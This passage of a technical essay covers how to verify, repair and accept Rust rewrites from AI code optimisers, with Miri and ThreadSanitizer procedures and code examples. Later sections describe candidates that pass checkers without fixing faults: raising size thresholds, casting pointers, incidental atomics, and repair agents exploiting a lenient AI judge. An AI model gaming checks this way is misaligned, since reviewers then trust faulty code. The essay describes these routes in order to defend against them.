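The faults found in Bun don't give a failure rate, because people looked for them where they expected trouble. Estimating a rate would require taking a random sample of functions, testing each by trying to misuse it, and counting how many fail. Even then, the rate would apply to a faithful translation from Zig, and an AI searching for faster code may introduce different faults.

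None of these studies measured how often an AI optimiser's final programs break the aliasing rules. The nearest evidence is the review of ParEVO's four printed Rust rewrites, which found faults in three. Yang and colleagues chose which programs to print, so the four are not a random sample, and even a random sample with that result would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The review also relied on reading the code rather than running Miri.

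It is also unknown whether selecting for speed makes such faults more common. To find out, researchers would have to run the same race and aliasing checks on the starting program, the first version that passed the tests and the final one. Some of ParEVO's faults were already in the human-written code, and one rewrite probably removed a data race, so counting faults only in the final programs would be misleading.

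Comparing AI with human programmers is difficult for a similar reason. Jung and colleagues found undefined behaviour in 7.8% of the Rust libraries whose tests they ran under Miri. Many libraries contain no unsafe code of their own, so a parallel rewrite built on raw pointers is riskier than the average library, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A team that uses an optimiser regularly can collect its own figures, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If Miri and ThreadSanitizer find nothing in 30 final programs, up to 9.5% of the optimiser's final programs could still have a fault that these tools would detect on the chosen tests.

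## Repairing the code and deciding whether to accept it

When a check finds a fault in a rewrite, a reviewer can often remove the fault and keep most of the speed. The best repairs let the compiler check the result, because its checks cover every safe caller and every thread schedule. Raw pointers are the last resort, because someone has to justify each one by hand.

### Repairs that the compiler can check

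The first choice of repair is to give each thread its own part of the data. In this example, `fill` writes to a range of an array. It takes a pointer and a length before the repair and a slice afterwards.

```rust
// Before
let addr = data.as_mut_ptr() as usize;
thread::scope(|s| {
    s.spawn(move || unsafe { fill(addr as *mut u64, mid) });
    s.spawn(move || unsafe { fill((addr as *mut u64).add(mid), len - mid) });
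});

// After
let (left, right) = data.split_at_mut(mid);
thread::scope(|s| {
    s.spawn(|| fill(left));
    s.spawn(|| fill(right));
});
```

`split_at_mut` returns two exclusive references that don't overlap. If both threads used `left`, the program wouldn't compile. For more tasks, Rayon's `par_chunks_mut` gives each task a block of the array, and `par_iter_mut` gives each a single element. A recursive algorithm such as merge sort can split its output at every level and pass the halves to `rayon::join`.

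If the tasks combine their results, a parallel library can do the combining:

```rust
// Before
data.par_iter().for_each(|x| unsafe { TOTAL += *x });

// After
let total: u64 = data.par_iter().sum();
```

The first version has a data race on `TOTAL`. In the second, tasks only read the array, and Rayon adds up their partial sums. Map and scan can similarly replace other shared writes.

Even in irregular programs, these two repairs can handle most accesses to shared data. In the 14 programs that Abdi and colleagues translated, 11% of these accesses were in read-only tasks, and another 60% followed patterns that Rayon's interface makes safe without run-time checks. The remaining 29% were irregular and need another approach.

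### Repairing the matching program with atomics

When the input decides which elements each task touches, the next choice is to make the shared values atomic. This suits ParEVO's maximal matching rewrite, which reads and writes its `matched` flags through a raw pointer. In simplified form:

```rust
// Before
let matched: Vec<bool> = /* n times false */;
let mp = matched.as_ptr() as usize;
// reserve
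if unsafe { *(mp as *const bool).add(u) || *(mp as *const bool).add(v) } {
    return false;
}
// commit
unsafe {
    *(mp as *mut bool).add(u) = true;
    *(mp as *mut bool).add(v) = true;
}

// After
let matched: Vec<AtomicBool> = /* n times AtomicBool::new(false) */;
// reserve
if matched[u].load(Relaxed) || matched[v].load(Relaxed) {
    return false;
}
// commit
matched[u].store(true, Relaxed);
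matched[v].store(true, Relaxed);
```

The repaired function contains no unsafe code. It no longer writes through a pointer from `as_ptr`, and ordinary indexing restores the bounds checks, so a malformed edge stops the program instead of causing undefined behaviour. The repair can keep ParEVO's other changes, but only timing it would show how much of the 7% speedup remains.

Abdi and colleagues warn that using atomics gets code past the compiler's checks but does not make the algorithm correct. If the matching program's reserve and commit phases could overlap, the repaired version would still have no data race, but a thread processing an edge could read an outdated `false`, and the program could then match one vertex twice. The reviewer still has to confirm that `spec_for` joins its threads between phases.

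### When `Relaxed` is enough, and its cost

`Relaxed` is enough for the matching flags because a task needs only the flag's value, and the joins order everything else. Code needs `Release` and `Acquire` when one thread uses an atomic to signal that other data is ready. *Understanding Memory Ordering in Rust* lists typical cases: locks, queues between threads, data that a program initialises on first use, and notifications that a task has finished.

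In *Understanding the Processor*, a chapter of her textbook, Bos shows the instructions that Rust's compiler produces for a 32-bit integer:

| Operation | x86-64 | 64-bit Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | `mov` | `ldr` |
| `Relaxed` load | `mov` | `ldr` |
| Ordinary store | `mov` | `str` |
| `Relaxed` store | `mov` | `str` |
| Ordinary `x += 10` | `add` | `ldr`, `add`, `str` |
| `Relaxed` `fetch_add(10)` | `lock add` | A loop of `ldxr`, `add`, `stxr`, `cbnz` |

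A `Relaxed` load or store takes the processor no longer than an ordinary one, although it can prevent some compiler optimisations. A fetch-and-add is slower than an ordinary addition. On x86, the `lock` prefix makes the addition indivisible. On the first 64-bit Arm processors, the load, addition and store run in a loop. The store instruction, `stxr`, fails if another thread has written to the location since the load, and the loop then repeats. The processor may track a larger block of memory than the variable, so writes to neighbouring data can also force a retry. Later Arm processors can do the addition in one instruction.

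Abdi and colleagues found that `Relaxed` loads and stores added almost no overhead in measurements that included maximal matching on a road network with 58 million edges and a synthetic graph with 200 million. The matching repair should therefore lose very little speed. Their result doesn't cover fetch-and-add, which they did not need in these programs.

### Keeping a raw pointer

Sometimes the safe versions are too slow. For example, the sorting loop that writes to `out[offsets[i]]` may handle structures too large for atomics, which leaves only locks or run-time checks. A raw pointer can then be reasonable if it has permission to write and the program never creates overlapping exclusive references. The example uses integers for brevity.

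```rust
// Before
let addr = out.as_ptr() as usize;
(0..n).into_par_iter().for_each(|i| {
    let all = unsafe { slice::from_raw_parts_mut(addr as *mut u64, n) };
    all[offsets[i]] = input[i];
});

// After
struct Output(Vec<UnsafeCell<u64>>);
unsafe impl Sync for Output {}

impl Output {
    /// # Safety
    /// No other thread may access element `i` during this call.
    unsafe fn write(&self, i: usize, value: u64) {
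        unsafe { *self.0[i].get() = value }
    }
}

(0..n).into_par_iter().for_each(|i| {
    // SAFETY: the sort gives every item a different offset.
    unsafe { out.write(offsets[i], input[i]) }
});
```

In the first version, every task makes an exclusive reference to the whole array from a pointer that must not be used for writing. In the second, `UnsafeCell` permits the write, and each task accesses one element without making an exclusive reference. Indexing still checks the bounds. Unlike `add_one` in the earlier `Counter` type, `write` is an unsafe function, so each caller must ensure that the condition in the function's comment holds.

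If `out` has to remain an ordinary array, the program can call `as_mut_ptr` once before the loop and use only pointers derived from that one until the loop ends. Either way, the comment about different offsets must be true for every input that safe code can supply. If it isn't, the function needs a run-time check, even if the check slows it down.

### What automatic repair achieves

Language models can make some of these repairs. *Unlocking a New Rust Programming Experience* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes RustBrain, which takes a program that fails under Miri and generates several plans for fixing it. Separate agents then replace unsafe operations with safe ones, add assertions or change the code's logic. If a change introduces more errors, RustBrain returns to the version with the fewest.

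Jiang and colleagues tested their repair system on faulty programs from Miri's test collection. With GPT-4 and a database of earlier repairs, 94.3% of the repaired programs passed Miri, but only 80.4% passed and also behaved acceptably. About one in seven of the repairs that passed Miri therefore changed the program's intended behaviour. They judged behaviour against versions repaired by developers, and they acknowledge that this is partly subjective. The system took 91 seconds on average to repair a data race, compared with 336 seconds for a human expert.

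The difference between the two percentages is easy to reproduce with the shared counter. Suppose Miri reports a data race when several threads add 1 to it:

```rust
// Silences the report but can still lose updates
let n = counter.load(Relaxed);
counter.store(n + 1, Relaxed);

// Restores the intended count
counter.fetch_add(1, Relaxed);
```

Both versions pass Miri's race check, so only a test of the final total can distinguish them. An added assertion can also prevent a report by stopping the program before the bad access. This is a proper repair if the input was invalid, as with a malformed edge, but not if the program should have handled that input.

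*AkiraRust* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to RustBrain and gives another example, in which a program allocates memory with one alignment and frees it with another. Changing either value could stop Miri from reporting an error, but the right choice depends on the alignment the programmer wanted. All of AkiraRust's repairs passed Miri, and about 92% passed a check of their behaviour. GPT-5 on its own had a 75% pass rate under Miri.

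The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the behaviour was judged by an agent that writes its own tests. In a separate evaluation, this agent accepted 10 of every 88 programs that behaved wrongly. AkiraRust also uses the agent during the repair, so it can keep changing a program until the agent wrongly accepts it.

The programs in Miri's collection are small, and each was built to show a known fault. They are also public, so models may have seen them in training. These results therefore don't show how well newer models would repair a large graph program. A reviewer should treat an automatic repair as a new rewrite and test both its behaviour and whether it follows the language's rules.

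### An acceptance procedure

1. **List the unsafe code.** For each new or changed unsafe block, unsafe function and declaration such as `unsafe impl Sync`, write down what it assumes and what guarantees that assumption. Include safe code in the same module that the guarantee depends on.
2. **Repair what is cheap to repair.** Time the safer version, and shorten the list accordingly.
3. **Run Miri on small inputs.** Use two or three threads, many seeds, awkward data and both aliasing models.
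4. **Run ThreadSanitizer on medium inputs.** They should be large enough to keep several workers busy. If the rewrite removed bounds checks or calls C code, run AddressSanitizer too.
5. **Explore the schedules of the core.** Extract the function that shares memory, and test it with two threads and a few elements.
6. **Change the machine and the compiler.** Run the optimised build on Arm as well as x86, and try another compiler version.

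The first step would already reveal the out-of-range read in ParEVO's matching rewrite. The list would include the condition that the raw read is safe only if `u` and `v` are less than the length of the array, and the reviewer would find nothing that guarantees this.

*Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines 21 standard tags for listing the common assumptions behind unsafe code, such as those about alignment, valid memory or aliasing. The tags fit 96.1% of the public unsafe functions in Rust's standard library. A tool compares the tags at each call with those the called function requires. The researchers also audited the library and corrected the documentation of 27 functions, and the Rust project accepted all the corrections.

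One of their examples shows why a list goes out of date. A constructor stores a pointer, and a method later reads eight bytes through it with a function that accepts any alignment. In the next version, the method uses a faster read that requires eight-byte alignment. The constructor's signature hasn't changed, so existing callers still compile, but they may now cause undefined behaviour. An AI optimiser could easily make the same change. The tool can report a missing tag, but a person still has to check that the stated assumption is true.

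Using several checkers also helps because one can catch bugs that another misses. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026) combines AddressSanitizer with Miri for this reason when confirming bugs in code converted from C.

| Check | Result that stops acceptance | Result that needs investigation |
|---|---|---|
| List of unsafe code | An assumption that safe code can break, or that nobody can justify | An assumption that depends on another library |
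| Miri | A data race, an out-of-bounds access, or an aliasing fault under both models | A fault only under Stacked Borrows; an unsupported operation |
| ThreadSanitizer | A race in the rewrite with no sign of missed synchronisation | A report near a fence or an unchecked library |
| Schedule exploration | A race or a failed assertion in a fair test | A search that ends before covering every schedule |
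| Second processor or compiler | A wrong result | A difference that may be rounding |

A reviewer who stops acceptance can repair the rewrite instead of discarding it, then add the failing input to the tests and start again. Clean tool reports don't fill a gap in the list of assumptions, because the tools ran the code on only some inputs. The author can fill the gap with a proof or a run-time check, or mark the function unsafe and document the condition, as Bun's developers did with `PathString`.

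### When the gain is too small

A reviewer should compare the unsafe version with the fastest safe one, not with the original program. If an unsafe version that uses raw pointers is 7% faster than the original and the safe one is 5% faster, the raw pointers save only about 2% of the running time.

By Yang and colleagues' measurements, even the full 7% saves only about 0.014 seconds per run in this case, so it takes about 260,000 runs to save one hour. If an unproved assumption fails after release, a programmer could spend much more than an hour dealing with the failure, since it may be hard to reproduce.

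Yang and colleagues argue that a long search is worthwhile for programs that may run trillions of times. Over a trillion runs, the matching rewrite would save more than 400 years of running time, but a fault that occurs once in a billion runs would cause a thousand failures. Such heavy use justifies paying someone to prove the assumption, and makes it harder to defend accepting the code without a proof.

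A large speedup can justify more work on proving the assumptions the code relies on, but it doesn't make them true. For gains of a few per cent, keeping the safe version is usually better.

### Putting the checks into the fitness function

An AI optimiser could run many of these checks itself and give a score of 0 to any candidate that fails one. A smaller penalty would not be enough. If a race lowered a program's score by 10%, a racy program that ran 20% faster would still score higher than a correct one. The running time used in the score should still come from the ordinary build, since the checking tools distort it. The evaluator can also add the tool's report to the next prompt, as ParEVO does with compiler messages, so that the model can try to repair the fault.

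The evaluator should run the cheapest checks first:

1. Compile every candidate, with unsafe code forbidden unless the user has allowed it, and search the source for code that detects or disables a checker.
2. Run the ordinary tests and the timer.
3. Run Miri on candidates fast enough to enter the next prompt or become the best so far.
4. Run ThreadSanitizer on those that pass Miri.
5. Leave schedule exploration, Arm tests and the review of assumptions for the final few.

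Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates and 50 of them reach the third step. A test that normally takes 1 millisecond would take about 7 seconds in Miri at the 7,000-fold slowdown measured earlier. Running it with each of 64 seeds under both aliasing models would take about 15 minutes of processor time per candidate. Ten ThreadSanitizer runs of a program that normally takes 0.2 seconds on 32 threads would add about 16 minutes at a 15-fold slowdown. For 50 candidates, the total is about 26 hours of processor time, or 25 minutes on a fully used 64-core machine. Checking all 1,000 would take about 8 hours on the same machine.

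### Programs that pass because the checker misses the fault

Once a checker is part of the score, the search favours any program that passes it, including programs with faults the checker misses, even if the model doesn't intend to evade it. If a candidate switches to raw pointers above 10,000 elements and the Miri tests use only 100, the tests never run the raw-pointer code. Raising the threshold from 50 to 10,000 could therefore turn a failure into a pass without fixing the fault.

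Other changes can hide faults too. Casting pointers to integers weakens Miri's aliasing check, and an added atomic counter can hide a race from ThreadSanitizer by happening to order the two accesses. Races can also stay hidden if the program does its work on one thread when it detects few processors.

The evaluator can block some of these routes. It can set the threshold and the number of threads itself, require strict provenance, and record which lines Miri executed. A candidate with an unsafe line that never ran under Miri would score 0. This rule doesn't ensure that two threads reached the line at the same time, or that the tests included the input that breaks it.

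If many faulty candidates are tested, at least one is likely to pass random checks by luck, just as with repeated tests. If 50 candidates each have a fault that appears with 5% of seeds, the chance that at least one passes all 64 seeds is about 85%. Retesting that candidate with 64 new seeds would catch the fault about 96% of the time. The final review should therefore use new seeds and tests that the optimiser has never seen.

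### Optimisers that already include stronger checks

Of the published systems discussed here, Devadiga's, which parallelises C and C++ programs, comes closest to this approach because it rejects programs that fail a sanitiser. Devadiga reports speedups of 4.2 to 13.1 times on matrix multiplication, slightly more than the conventional optimiser Polly achieved. This suggests that a system can check for races and still produce fast code, at least on a regular problem where the threads' work is easy to separate.

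*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) cites LLM-Vectorizer, in which GPT-4 rewrites loops to use vector instructions and Alive2, a formal verification tool, checks that the new code has the same meaning as the original. Vector instructions run within one thread, so this check doesn't address races between threads.

Chen and Nalla's *Closing the verification loop, Part 2* describes an optimiser that deploys new code without human review. Their company, Datadog, uses it on a service that combines measurements from customers' computers. The optimiser receives one part of the incoming traffic, and the evaluator holds back the rest. The evaluator rejects any candidate whose output on the held-back messages differs from the original's, so a program can't pass by storing the expected answers. Machine-checked proofs cover memory safety in the libraries that decode the messages, but not the evolved function,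 which runs in a WebAssembly sandbox that keeps it from reaching the rest of the server's memory.

In one test, throughput rose from 7,106 to 26,263 messages per second. Chen and Nalla attribute the gain to hard-coding a customer's settings before compilation and to replacing a search of every filter with a single table lookup. Neither change needs a raw pointer. Chen and Nalla describe no check for races or aliasing, and the sandbox would not stop a fault inside it from producing a wrong answer.

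None of the papers on these systems reports running an aliasing checker such as Miri on the candidates. Yang and colleagues leave formal verification inside ParEVO's loop to future work.
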